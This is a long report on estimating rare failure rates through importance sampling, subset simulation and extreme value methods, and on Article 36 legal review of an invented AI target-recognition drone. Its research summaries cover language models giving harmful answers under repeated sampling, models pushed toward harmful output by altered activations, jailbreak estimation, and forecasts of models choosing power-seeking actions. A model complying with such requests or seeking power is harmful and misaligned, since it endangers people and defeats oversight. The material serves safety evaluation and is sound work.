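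Suppose a system fails when a disturbance exceeds 4, and the disturbance follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability of failure is 3.2 in 100,000, and plain simulation needs about 3.2 million runs to estimate it with a relative error of 10%. If testers draw from a normal distribution with mean 4 and the same standard deviation, about half the runs fail. They weight each failure by exp(8 − 4x), where x is the disturbance, so a failure at 4 counts as 0.00034 and one at 5 as 0.000006. About 450 runs then give the same precision.

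The saving depends on f being right. If the true spread is 1.1 instead of 1, the probability of failure is about 1.4 in 10,000, more than four times as high. Because every weight uses the assumed spread, extra runs narrow the margin of error around the wrong answer without revealing the mistake.

Scarce data makes this worse. Sixty real measurements of the disturbance would leave its spread uncertain by about 18% either way, and a spread 18% larger would raise the probability of failure elevenfold. This calculation also assumes that the normal curve still holds at 4, a value that 60 measurements would almost certainly not reach. Testers can at least check how much the assumed spread matters without running the simulator again, by recalculating the weights of the same 450 runs for a spread of 1.1. The result is about as precise as the original estimate. If the new probability would change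 the decision, the next step is to measure the disturbance better.

Testers can also miss a region where the system fails. If it fails below −4 as well as above 4, the true probability doubles, but 450 runs centred on 4 will almost certainly include none below −4. The estimate will be half the true value but look just as precise as before. For the invented drone, this could happen if testers concentrated on muddy emblems and never sampled the netting that causes as many misses.

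A language model usually picks its answer at random from many possible ones. It assigns each possible answer to a question an exact probability, so testers with access to those probabilities don't have to guess them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of several models to make harmful answers more likely, then weighted the answers by their probability under the original model. Their estimates generally matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

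Asking a model the same question many times can reveal harmful answers that asking once would miss. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave one answer to each. When it gave 10,000 answers to each, it complied at least once with 74% of them. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of events as rare as 1 in a billion by altering the models' parameters, although their largest model had only about 2.6 billion parameters.

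Each of these probabilities applies to one fixed input, but nobody knows exactly what users will ask. When Angell and colleagues reworded one request without trying to trick Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. An error in the assumed mix of requests could therefore matter far more than sampling error. The method also relies on another AI model to decide which answers are harmful, and that model can be wrong.

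### Accelerated driving tests

Importance sampling is hard to apply to traffic because a crash may depend on many decisions by many drivers. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make those decisions. They modeled ordinary driving from recorded traffic, then trained the simulated cars around a self-driving car to make a dangerous move, such as cutting in, when it would be most informative.

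Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because crashes were so rare that the program had almost nothing to learn from. Deleting the uneventful moments, which made up 99.3% of the time steps, and joining up the rest solved this for a program trained simply to cause crashes. The same approach was used to train the test traffic.

In a basic highway test, the self-driving car crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000 runs among the trained cars, compared with 1.6 in 10 million in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the two crash-rate estimates agreed within the precision of the test. Getting the margin of error down to 30% of the crash rate took 190 million runs in ordinary traffic but only 91,000 with the trained cars. At a simulated roundabout, the number of runs needed fell from 8.9 million to 3,760. The researchers also drove a real car among simulated vehicles on two test tracks.

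One of Feng and colleagues' training variants made crashes more and more frequent but led to an underestimate of the crash rate, so a harder test doesn't necessarily estimate risk better. They call their main method unbiased, meaning that it gives the same answer on average as their model of ordinary traffic. The method can't correct errors in that model.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) proposes a safety assessment for self-driving cars that includes this approach. One vehicle near the tested car departs from ordinary behaviour while the rest drive naturally. The weight of a run is the product of the weights of that vehicle's decisions, so errors in those weights multiply. If a crash requires two cut-ins, and real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the estimated probability of that crash will be about a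 quarter of the true one.

*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) criticises rare-event methods because they commonly rely on simplified probabilistic models, which can make the simulated traffic less realistic. It proposes searching directly over vehicle paths and penalising departures from normal driving. The penalty makes the failures more plausible, but evaluators must still estimate how probable they are before using them to support a claim about the system.

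### Splitting a rare event into stages

Subset simulation treats a rare failure as a series of less rare steps. Testers need a score that rises as a run gets closer to failure. They simulate 1,000 random cases and keep the 100 with the highest scores. The lowest score among those is the first threshold. They make small random changes to these cases to produce 900 new ones, rejecting any that score below the threshold, and adjust the process so that the cases stay in their natural proportions. They keep the top 100 of the new 1,000 and repeat until enough cases fail. They then estimate the probability of failure by multiplying the fractions kept in each round by the fraction of the final 1,000 that fail.

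For the normal disturbance, the thresholds would be about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72. A tenth of the cases that pass one threshold also pass the next, and about 32% of those above 3.72 also exceed 4, so the probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.32, or 3.2 in 100,000. This takes 4,600 runs and gives a relative error of about 20% at best, because cases made from the same parent resemble one another. Plain simulation would need about 790,000 runs for a 20% error. Importance sampling needs fewer runs here, but testers have to know where to sample, whereas subset simulation can locate the failures without that knowledge if the score is good.

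Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied this method to language models that give far too long responses. The score was the length of the response in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. After 3,700 prompts, the researchers estimated the probability of a response reaching 20,000 tokens at about 3 in 10,000. They could compare the method with direct sampling in four cases, all on other models, and the average estimates agreed with the direct sampling results.

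The researchers created the prompts by converting random numbers into text using another model's vocabulary, so the results do not show rates in ordinary use. For one Nvidia model, changing the model that supplied the vocabulary reduced the estimated probability from 55% to 0.9%.

Subset simulation fails when scores don't worsen as cases get closer to a failure. Suppose testers score the invented drone by how late it recognises each ambulance. The recognition function is slow on muddy emblems, but it handles torn ones normally until the tear reaches a certain size, and then it misses them completely. Cases with small tears get ordinary scores, so the testers discard them in the first stage. The later stages explore muddy emblems in increasing detail and may never return to torn ones.

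Some failures have no natural score. *SCARCE* (2026) gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to break its safety rules, and proposes learning from data which cases are close to failure. In a test on images of handwritten digits, where the right answer was known from mass simulation, this cut the average error by a factor of 400 to 500 compared with the traditional method, which consistently counted too many failures. Ties can also distort the result. If many responses have exactly the same length, for example, the top tenth is no longer clearly defined.

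### Extrapolating from the worst cases

When testers can't produce the failure itself, they can use extreme value theory to extrapolate from the worst cases they have. This branch of statistics describes how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows. Under fairly general conditions, these largest values follow one of three families of curves, whatever the distribution of the ordinary values.

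Suppose the invented drone sends its list at 100 metres. In 1,000 simulated encounters, 100 vehicles are still unrecognised at 400 metres and 10 at 300 metres. If the number keeps falling tenfold with every 100 metres, the drone will miss about 1 vehicle in 10,000. But if 1 vehicle in 2,000 has markings that the function can't recognise at any distance, the true miss rate is six times that forecast, and there is a 61% chance that none of the 1,000 encounters included such a vehicle. Extrapolation fails when the cases beyond the data have a different cause from those within it.

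Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the theory to forecast failures that appear only when a language model has many users. They studied older Claude models from Anthropic, where most of the team worked. In their main experiments, they had another model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability, p, that each request would produce a particular harmful answer. This gave them a measure of risk even for requests the model nearly always refused.

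They converted each probability into a score, −log(−log p), and took the ten highest scores from a test set of 100 to 1,000 requests. The theory predicts that, in the upper tail, plotting the logarithm of the share of requests above each score against the score gives a straight line. They fitted that line and extended it to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which they call the log-normal method. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

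| Forecast | Extreme value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a harmful answer to the worst request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests with a probability above a set threshold | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, forecast from 1,000 requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, but a few very bad forecasts probably account for much of it. The worst-request forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. These forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem is likely to appear, but too rough to support a precise limit such as 1 in 1,000.

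In a separate experiment, Jones and colleagues varied the standing instructions given to a model and forecast how often it would choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts were off by about one order of magnitude on average, compared with four for the log-normal method.

The forecasts assume that future requests resemble those in the test, which may not hold if attackers change their approach after seeing the model refuse. In most cases, the researchers also checked the forecasts only up to a few hundred times the size of the test, while a popular model receives billions of requests. Most of their experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which misses harmful answers that are worded differently. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability of any harmful answer. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast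 the worst cases in the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But the random split could put rewordings of the same request in both groups, which makes forecasting easier than it would be for new requests.

### When a search finds nothing

In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues' search found no near collision, and they couldn't tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. Jones and colleagues add that a search can miss a failure because it covers the wrong kind of input or gets stuck on a case that scores better than similar cases but isn't the best overall. Some mathematical methods can prove that a model of a system contains no failure, but they usually require simplifying the model.

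The more likely a search is to find a failure that exists, the more an empty result should reassure testers. Suppose they think it equally likely that the invented drone has a serious weakness and that it doesn't. If the search finds 90% of such weaknesses, an empty result lowers the probability of a weakness from 50% to 9%. If it finds only 30%, the probability is still 41%. Testers can estimate the search's detection rate by planting faults, or by running it on old versions with known weaknesses. The estimate is probably too high, because known faults tend to be easier to find.

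Coverage measures show which conditions a search has tested. The six factors listed for the invented drone (light, weather, dirt, damage, emblem and distance) give 2,880 combinations, but only 219 pairs of conditions, such as dusk with a muddy emblem. Each encounter covers 15 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen encounters can cover them all. Those encounters would expose a weakness that always appears when two conditions meet, but probably not one that needs three conditions or one that causes a miss only 5% of the time.

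A different measure, the Good–Turing estimate, indicates how much remains unseen. If encounters arrive at random in the proportions of real use, the chance that the next one will bring a new combination of conditions is roughly the share of encounters so far whose combination has appeared exactly once. If 30 of the invented drone's 60 real encounters had a combination that appeared only once, about half of future encounters would involve a new combination. Testers could continue with a larger random sample until the estimate was well below the 0.1% that the claim allows. Otherwise, failures in untested combinations alone could exceed that limit. The estimate doesn't work for a directed search, because the cases aren't chosen at random.

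Testers also need a rule for when to stop. Salako and Muhammad cite a call for a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop scenario-based tests of self-driving cars and for estimating the remaining risk. Testers estimating a probability can set the required precision in advance, as Feng and colleagues did with their 30% margin. If they use importance sampling, they should also keep testing if one or two heavily weighted failures account for most of the estimate.

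Testers can keep searching until they have used a minimum budget and several independent searches, with different methods and starting points, have stopped finding new kinds of failure. Lee and colleagues kept finding more near collisions as they allowed more computing time, so an empty result from a short search would have meant little. Even a long search doesn't give a failure rate, but testers can estimate one by following the search with random runs that include operating conditions in realistic proportions and applying the failure-free formula to the results.

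## Reviewing a weapon's legality under Article 36

Tests of the hypothetical drone produce miss rates and a list of conditions in which it fails. A lawyer needs more than these results to decide whether a state could use the drone lawfully. An inaccurate weapon can be lawful if commanders use it only where its errors do little harm, and the injuries a weapon causes can make it unlawful even if it is very accurate.

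Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that the duty is meant to keep weapons that would always be unlawful off the battlefield and to restrict those that would sometimes be unlawful. For a recognition function whose errors depend on light and mud, most of the legal work is deciding how to restrict its use.

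### When the review takes place and who does it

The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. Study includes research that the state pays a company or university to do. A state that is developing surveillance software for its police must start a review once it decides the software would also be useful in war. Buchan suggests that a review can be fairly light at the study stage and more intensive during development. The review before entry into service can be shorter if the earlier ones found the weapon lawful.

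That last suggestion suits a new artillery shell better than a learned function. The most important evidence about the hypothetical drone becomes available late, and the version that enters service may not be the one that lawyers reviewed during development. An early review is still worthwhile, because a lawyer who asks at the study stage how the drone will recognise a red crescent can influence which images the developer collects.

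Article 36 doesn't specify who should do the review. Some states have standing committees, but a state can also convene a committee for one weapon or leave the job to a single official. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an unofficial study of the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought advice from a commander's legal adviser could be enough. Buchan doubts this would work for complex AI, because an adviser in the field can't easily consult the engineers. The adviser may also not know all the relevant law. A review has to cover every rule that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law as well as international humanitarian law, the rules for armed conflict.

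### Whether the duty binds every state

Article 36 is a treaty obligation for the more than 170 states that are parties to Additional Protocol I. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. The real number may be higher because states usually keep their reviews secret. But a 2015 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) concluded that the vast majority of states had no review procedure.

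The United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol. A state outside a treaty can still have the same duty under customary international law, which develops when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The US government reviews its weapons but describes this as policy, and says it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel calls legal reviews the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not call them a customary duty.

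Those who think the duty is customary can point to the treaty's many parties and to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which included an earlier commitment to review new weapons. International courts have sometimes treated very wide participation in a treaty as evidence of custom. Buchan sees two problems with this argument. Most parties apparently don't do what Article 36 requires, and the practice of states outside the treaty matters most, since parties may be acting only because the treaty binds them. The United States and Israel are the only non-parties known to conduct reviews, and neither accepts that custom requires them.

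Another argument relies on Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes these rules, holds that this implies a duty to review new weapons. Buchan agrees, but considers the duty narrower than the one in Article 36. It would require states to review a weapon before it goes into service, but not during study or development, and to check only whether it complies with international humanitarian law.

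This narrower duty is more convincing, because a state can hardly ensure that its forces respect the law if nobody has checked whether they can do so with the weapons it gives them. Under this duty, if the invented drone's developer worked for a state outside the protocol, the government would still have to check the finished drone, but wouldn't have to involve lawyers while the developer was choosing the training data.

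### Is it a weapon, a means or a method?

Article 36 prescribes no procedure, but Buchan sets out the main steps, drawing on a 2006 ICRC guide. The reviewer first decides whether the article applies. A weapon is something that forces can use to attack, and states generally include the whole weapon system. For example, the Netherlands and Switzerland say that a reviewer has to consider a targeting sensor along with the missile if the sensor is a critical component of the missile system. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence system as a single weapon system because it runs continuously from identifying a rocket to intercepting it.

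A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. SIPRI's 2017 study of Article 36 reviews includes in this category surveillance systems that collect and process information for targeting. On this definition, much decision-support software needs a review even though a person makes the final decision. Buchan's examples are three Israeli systems that the press reported on during the war in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel identifies buildings and other structures as possible targets, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would not qualify as a means of warfare.

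A method is the general way forces use a weapon or means, such as bombing from high altitude or attacking with drone swarms. It doesn't include the tactics of a particular unit.

If the invented drone carries missiles, its recognition function is part of a weapon system. If it only sends its list to the crew of another aircraft, the function is a means of warfare, because the list affects what they attack. A party to the protocol has to review it in both cases. According to Buchan, however, the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review an unarmed drone that supplies target lists, even though the drone's mistakes could kill the same people.

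### Is it prohibited outright?

The reviewer next looks for rules against this kind of weapon. Treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers, for example, but no treaty bans recognition software.

If no specific rule bans the weapon, the reviewer applies the general rules. International law prohibits weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, as well as weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, meaning that forces can't direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. For the invented drone, unnecessary suffering depends on the missile, while the software affects whether the drone is indiscriminate. If attackers relied on a function that labelled vehicles at random, the drone would probably be indiscriminate. A function that misses between 0.4% and 5% of ambulances is far from random, so the drone will probably pass this step even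 if the developer's claim is false.

Some lawyers would also test a weapon against the Martens Clause, a provision in several treaties that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific treaty rule applies. If the clause is an independent rule, a reviewer might have to reject any weapon that attacks people without a human decision. Buchan argues that state practice doesn't support this reading, and that the clause only helps lawyers interpret other rules.

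Reviewers assess a weapon's normal or expected use, and don't have to imagine every possible misuse. For an AI system, expected use includes conditions in which an enemy tries to deceive it. Buchan describes attackers who alter a school bus so that a recognition system classifies it as a military transport. The commander using the system hasn't misused it, but a reviewer can foresee this kind of attack, so the legal review should include the results of red-team exercises.

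### In which uses would it be unlawful?

A weapon that passes both tests may still be unlawful in some uses. Buchan argues that incendiary weapons, for example, are not banned in general, but that using them against people may cause unnecessary suffering. A reviewer could therefore approve an autonomous incendiary weapon only for attacks on structures, or on vehicles with nobody in or near them.

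The hardest rules for AI systems depend on the circumstances of each attack. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks at military objectives. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check their targets and minimise harm to civilians.

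Whether an attack is lawful can depend on what the attacker knows. Buchan gives the example of a soldier who fires into dense woodland after hearing something move. The attack is probably indiscriminate if she has no other information, but probably not if she is crossing enemy territory and intelligence reports have warned of an attack from that wood. A recognition test that records only images and labels would not capture what the soldier knew.

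Commanders usually make these judgements because they know the situation. A reviewer can't decide in advance whether a future strike will be proportionate, but can work out whether the system makes it harder to comply with these rules and what commanders need to know before using it. Buchan calls the review a "dyadic process" for this reason, meaning its results should also guide the people who use the weapon.

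His example is a self-driving vehicle with a machine gun that selects its own targets. In tests, it reliably distinguishes fighters from civilians at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which the vehicle is accurate enough. The checklist is the legal counterpart of the operating conditions in a reliability claim, and the same team should write both so they match.

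### What a miss rate means in law

No treaty sets an acceptable error rate. If the invented drone fails to recognize 1.5% of medical vehicles on the test range, the reviewer can't look up whether that is too many and has to work out how the rules apply to that figure.

A reviewer can begin by converting each piece of evidence into expected consequences. The table shows these for a campaign in which the fleet encounters 5,000 medical vehicles and nobody corrects the list.

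| Evidence | Miss rate | Medical vehicles on target lists |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's claim | Below 0.1% | Fewer than 5 |
| Simulated encounters | 0.4% | 20 |
| Staged encounters | 1.5% | 75 |
| Real encounters | No misses in 60, so up to 4.9% | Up to 245 |

To assess distinction, the reviewer needs to know how likely it is that a vehicle on the list is really an ambulance, which depends on the traffic as well as the miss rate. Suppose the function misses 1.5% of medical vehicles, and every other vehicle is military and goes on the list. On a supply road where 1 vehicle in 100 is medical, about 1 listed vehicle in 6,600 will be an ambulance. On a road outside a field hospital, where half the vehicles are medical, it will be about 1 in 68, so each strike there is about 100 times as likely to hit an ambulance. Even if the developer's claim were true, about 1 listed vehicle in 1,000 outside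 the hospital could be an ambulance.

A commander who attacks an ambulance by mistake has not necessarily broken the law. Much depends on what precautions were feasible, so the reviewer has to consider the whole system and the alternatives to it. Checking each listed vehicle on video is an obvious precaution in daylight, but it may achieve nothing at night with a thermal camera. If another available sensor can identify medical vehicles at night, a commander who relies on the drone alone may not have done everything feasible. If no such sensor is available, the commander may have to wait for daylight.

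Proportionality concerns incidental harm to civilians in an attack on a military objective, so it is less directly related to the miss rate than distinction and precautions are. If an attacker mistakes an ambulance for a military truck, the ambulance is the intended target, so the error mainly concerns those two rules. Proportionality becomes relevant when a civilian ambulance is beside a real tank. If the function misses the ambulance, the commander will underestimate the harm the attack may cause.

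A reviewer who accepted the drone for limited use might write:

> Commanders may use the target list only in daylight, on roads away from known medical units. Before each attack, the operator must view the vehicle on video and confirm that no protective emblem is visible. If mud, netting or distance could hide an emblem, the operator must treat the vehicle as unidentified.

Operators have to be able to follow such conditions. "Do not use against muddy ambulances" would be pointless, because the operator doesn't know in advance which vehicles are ambulances. But the operator can follow an instruction not to attack when the video is too poor to show an emblem. This works only if operators under time pressure recognise when the picture is too poor, which testers can check. If they don't, the condition offers little protection and the reviewer should impose a stricter one.

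### Where test evidence stops

Tests can measure how often the drone makes mistakes in stated conditions, which conditions make mistakes more frequent, and how many mistakes its operators catch. They can't establish a commander's duty in a particular attack, and they can't always determine a vehicle's status. Medical vehicles lose their protection if the enemy uses them to commit harmful acts, and usually only after a warning. If a camera shows a red cross on a truck full of ammunition, software that reads emblems can't determine whether the truck has lost its protection or whether anyone has given a warning.

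An accurate system can also raise serious legal problems that an accuracy score would not reveal. Even if Where's Daddy? always identified a person's home correctly, it would direct attacks to places where that person's family and neighbours were likely to be. Buchan argues that the risk of excessive harm to civilians comes from the system's purpose, and that a review should require commanders to estimate that harm carefully before every attack. They should also consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a less destructive munition.

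Callahan agrees that no simple accuracy score can test for proportionality. He suggests giving AI planning systems simulated problems and assessing their recommendations. In one, a command post is in a building near a school or clinic. Testers would check whether the system proposes a smaller munition, a different angle of attack or a method without explosives, and whether it advises against the strike when the expected harm is excessive.

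The answers are hard to mark because experienced lawyers can disagree about whether harm would be excessive. A high score may show only that the system agrees with whoever wrote the test. A reviewer can learn more by checking whether the system's advice is consistent. Callahan reports that when Scale AI and a Washington think tank tested language models on foreign-policy scenarios, the models recommended escalation more readily for the United States and Britain than for China, Russia or India. Testers could likewise change only a legally irrelevant detail of a strike problem, such as the name of the country. If the advice changes, the system has a fault, even if lawyers can't agree on the right answer.

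### Models that nobody can explain

Engineers often can't explain why a learned function gives a particular answer. Buchan warns that without a sound technical explanation, a good record of distinguishing fighters from civilians "may be more luck than judgement". He adds that the developer may have used incomplete, biased or synthetic training data, that some systems keep learning after deployment, and that attackers may tamper with them.

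His warning about luck is too strong for a long and representative test. If the invented drone recognised the ambulances in 2,995 independent encounters like those it would meet in the campaign, luck would be an unlikely cause, whether or not anyone understood how the function worked. But when data is scarce, reviewers don't have such a test and must judge conditions that testers have hardly sampled. An explanation of how the function works would help them a great deal. If engineers could show that it responds to the emblem and not to the tarmac under the vehicle, reviewers would have a reason to expect it to work on a dirt road.

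Buchan puts the burden on technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer can limit the system to defence or to stable and predictable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout. If such limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may conclude that forces can't use the system lawfully at all. So a lack of data should lead to tighter conditions, even when tests reveal no fault.

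A lawyer can't evaluate raw test files and shouldn't have to trust a single percentage. The developer of the invented drone could report results separately for each operating condition, with the number of encounters behind each one, and state where there were none. The reviewer would then see that the 60 real encounters include, say, only two at night, and could write the review's conditions accordingly. SIPRI's 2017 study argued that reviewers need a good grasp of computer science and robotics, though Buchan would accept enough understanding to question the experts.

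### Evidence from the seller

A state that buys a weapon has to review it, even if the manufacturer or another government has already declared it lawful. The ICRC's guide says this explicitly, and a military lawyer quoted by Buchan warns that sellers "may well make impressive assertions concerning accuracy, effects, or even legality". A buyer may also plan to use the weapon in ways the seller never considered. For example, tests in a desert war would be little help to a buyer whose forces fight in towns.

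The reviewer of an AI system may depend on the seller to explain the evidence, because the company's engineers may be the only people who know how they trained the model. Buchan accepts that reviewers may need to consult them. A reviewer should ask for the result of every test encounter, including failures, and the software version used in each. A working copy of the system is the most useful thing to request, because government testers can then run it on cases the company has never seen. If the seller refuses, the state can still buy the system but should not treat the seller's error rate as established.

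### Updates that call for a new review

Article 36 covers "new" weapons, and a modified weapon can count as new. Buchan would require another review after a material change, such as modifying software that defends a state's own networks so that it pursues attackers into the attackers' networks. He would not require one if a drone were made smaller and lighter to save fuel. He also holds that a state has to review a weapon again when the state's legal obligations change, for example because it joins a new treaty.

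It is much harder to say when retraining is material. Suppose the invented drone's developer retrains the function with new images each month but keeps its purpose, inputs and labels the same. The new version may still be worse at recognising red crescents. Replaying the 60 recorded encounters would not reliably reveal this, because there are too few of them.

A reviewer could deal with this by specifying in the original approval which changes trigger another review. New emblems, a different camera or a reduced role for the operator would always require a full legal review. After routine retraining, testers would repeat a fixed set of staged and simulated cases, and lawyers would review the weapon again only if the results were worse in any condition on which the approval depended. Commanders would keep using the approved version until the retrained one is cleared. This is less demanding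 than a full review every month and safer than assuming retraining changes nothing.

If a system learns while in use, reviewers would have no fixed version to approve. The simplest condition they could set is that learning be switched off during operations.

### Three national procedures

The United States, Britain and Australia have all published information about their procedures, although they rarely publish the reviews themselves.

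| State | Basis of the review | What it covers | Rule on later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Department of Defense policy | Weapons and weapon systems | A substantially different autonomous weapon needs new senior approval |
| United Kingdom | Article 36 | Weapons, means and methods | Any change in use or capability leads to another review |
| Australia | Article 36 | Weapons, means and methods | Review of autonomous weapons continues through acquisition and service |

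US Directive 3000.09, which sets policy on autonomy in weapons, adds checks to the ordinary legal review. The January 2023 version requires senior officials to approve most kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Lawyers carry out a preliminary review before the first decision and a full one before the second. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior approvals for urgent military need, but not the legal review. The directive also calls for new senior approval if changes to the algorithms, mission, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures make a system substantially different from the approved one.

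The invented drone would probably not need those senior approvals, because its operator chooses each target from the list, which makes it semi-autonomous under the directive. It would still need a legal review if it is part of a weapon system. That review would be a more important safeguard for the drone than for a weapon that attacks on its own, because fewer senior officials would examine the drone.

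Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2016 that it conducts its own review even when another state already uses the equipment and has reviewed it. Under the ministry's 2004 manual on the law of armed conflict, reviewers also consider how the law may develop. Buchan regards looking ahead in this way as policy rather than a requirement of Article 36, since a state would waste money on a weapon that a later treaty banned.

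Australia's 2024 guide goes furthest on timing, providing for reviews of autonomous weapons from inception and throughout their service. Reviewers can also find a weapon "generally lawful" but list considerations for its use, which is close to Buchan's idea of advice to commanders. Buchan rejects the view that Article 36 requires continuous review. But for a learned function that changes every month, Australia's approach is the better policy, whether or not the treaty requires it. None of these published rules sets a maximum error rate, so two careful reviewers could reach different conclusions about the same drone.

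### Whether national reviews are enough

Governments have argued for more than a decade about whether autonomous weapons need new international rules. Most of the debate has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted elements of a possible agreement.

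Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. Russia argued that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that states should decide for themselves how people control them. There is also a practical case for relying on national reviews, because a reviewer can examine secret test results and fit the conditions to one system and one mission, while a treaty has to use general terms that may soon be out of date.

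Austria replied at the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law. Few states are known to conduct reviews, which supports its concern. The state that wants the weapon also judges its legality, and secrecy prevents outsiders from telling a rigorous review from a superficial one.

The ICRC argues that existing law is not enough, however carefully states apply it. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The limit to military objects would also make testing easier, because testers can measure how often a function recognises a tank by its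 appearance, but no image shows whether a bus is currently carrying soldiers.

In December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) stated that governments "should" conduct legal reviews, review significant changes to how a weapon identifies and selects targets, and run tests that include realistic simulations. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that observers objected, saying these ought to be obligations. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, pointed out that Article 36 already makes reviews a legal duty for its parties. The GGE draft that the ICRC discussed in August called for testing in realistic and variable environments. It also required the functions that identify and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, but gave no number for either.

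By the group's last session, the paragraph on legal reviews used the word "must". According to the United Nations transcript of that session, Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, said that the word bound each state only as far as its existing obligations did, and that accepting it did not mean accepting a customary rule. The stronger word may therefore change little for states outside the protocol. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, though Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late deletions and fundamental changes.

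The CCW's review conference then met in Geneva in November. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on new rules, and that nearly 100 countries favoured a binding agreement. The United States was among the opponents. Because the conference decides by consensus, any one country could block a proposal. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November the delegates agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules. Switzerland's foreign ministry welcomed this as a mandate to begin drafting an instrument, while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down".

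Even a binding agreement might not cover the hypothetical drone, because its operator chooses each target and the experts' definition includes only systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. The group's chair recorded that a system's capability counts, whatever its designers intended, so the drone would meet the definition if a software setting allowed it to attack vehicles on its list by itself. Without that capability, the national review would be the main legal check on the drone.

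Only an agreement between states can create a common ban or a shared minimum standard for testing, but each state would still have to review its own systems to see whether they comply. States that oppose a treaty could strengthen their reviews now by publishing their methods, as Australia has, and by having people outside the weapons programme check the test evidence. Neither step would require them to reveal how a particular weapon performs.

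## Deciding whether to approve the system, and with what limits

An approving authority usually has to weigh several pieces of evidence, none of them decisive alone. For the hypothetical drone, it has 60 real encounters, 200 staged ones, 10,000 simulated ones and a legal review that would permit only some uses. Together these don't support the developer's claim of fewer than 1 miss in 1,000. The authority can still approve the drone on a weaker claim if it can work out what the evidence does support and restrict users to that.

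### Why the results should stay separate

Combining the invented drone's results gives 43 misses in 10,260 encounters, a miss rate of 0.42% with an upper limit of about 0.54%. That is far below the 3.8% limit from the staged trials, but 97% of the encounters are simulated, so the combined miss rate is nearly the same as the simulated one. The developer could lower the limit further by running more simulations, without learning anything new about real ambulances.

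The staged and simulated results also seem to disagree. If the function's true miss rate on the range were 0.4%, the chance of three or more misses in 200 encounters would be only about 5%. The staged encounters may have been harder than the simulator's mix of conditions, or the simulator may be too easy. The authority needs to know which, and averaging the two results would hide the disagreement.

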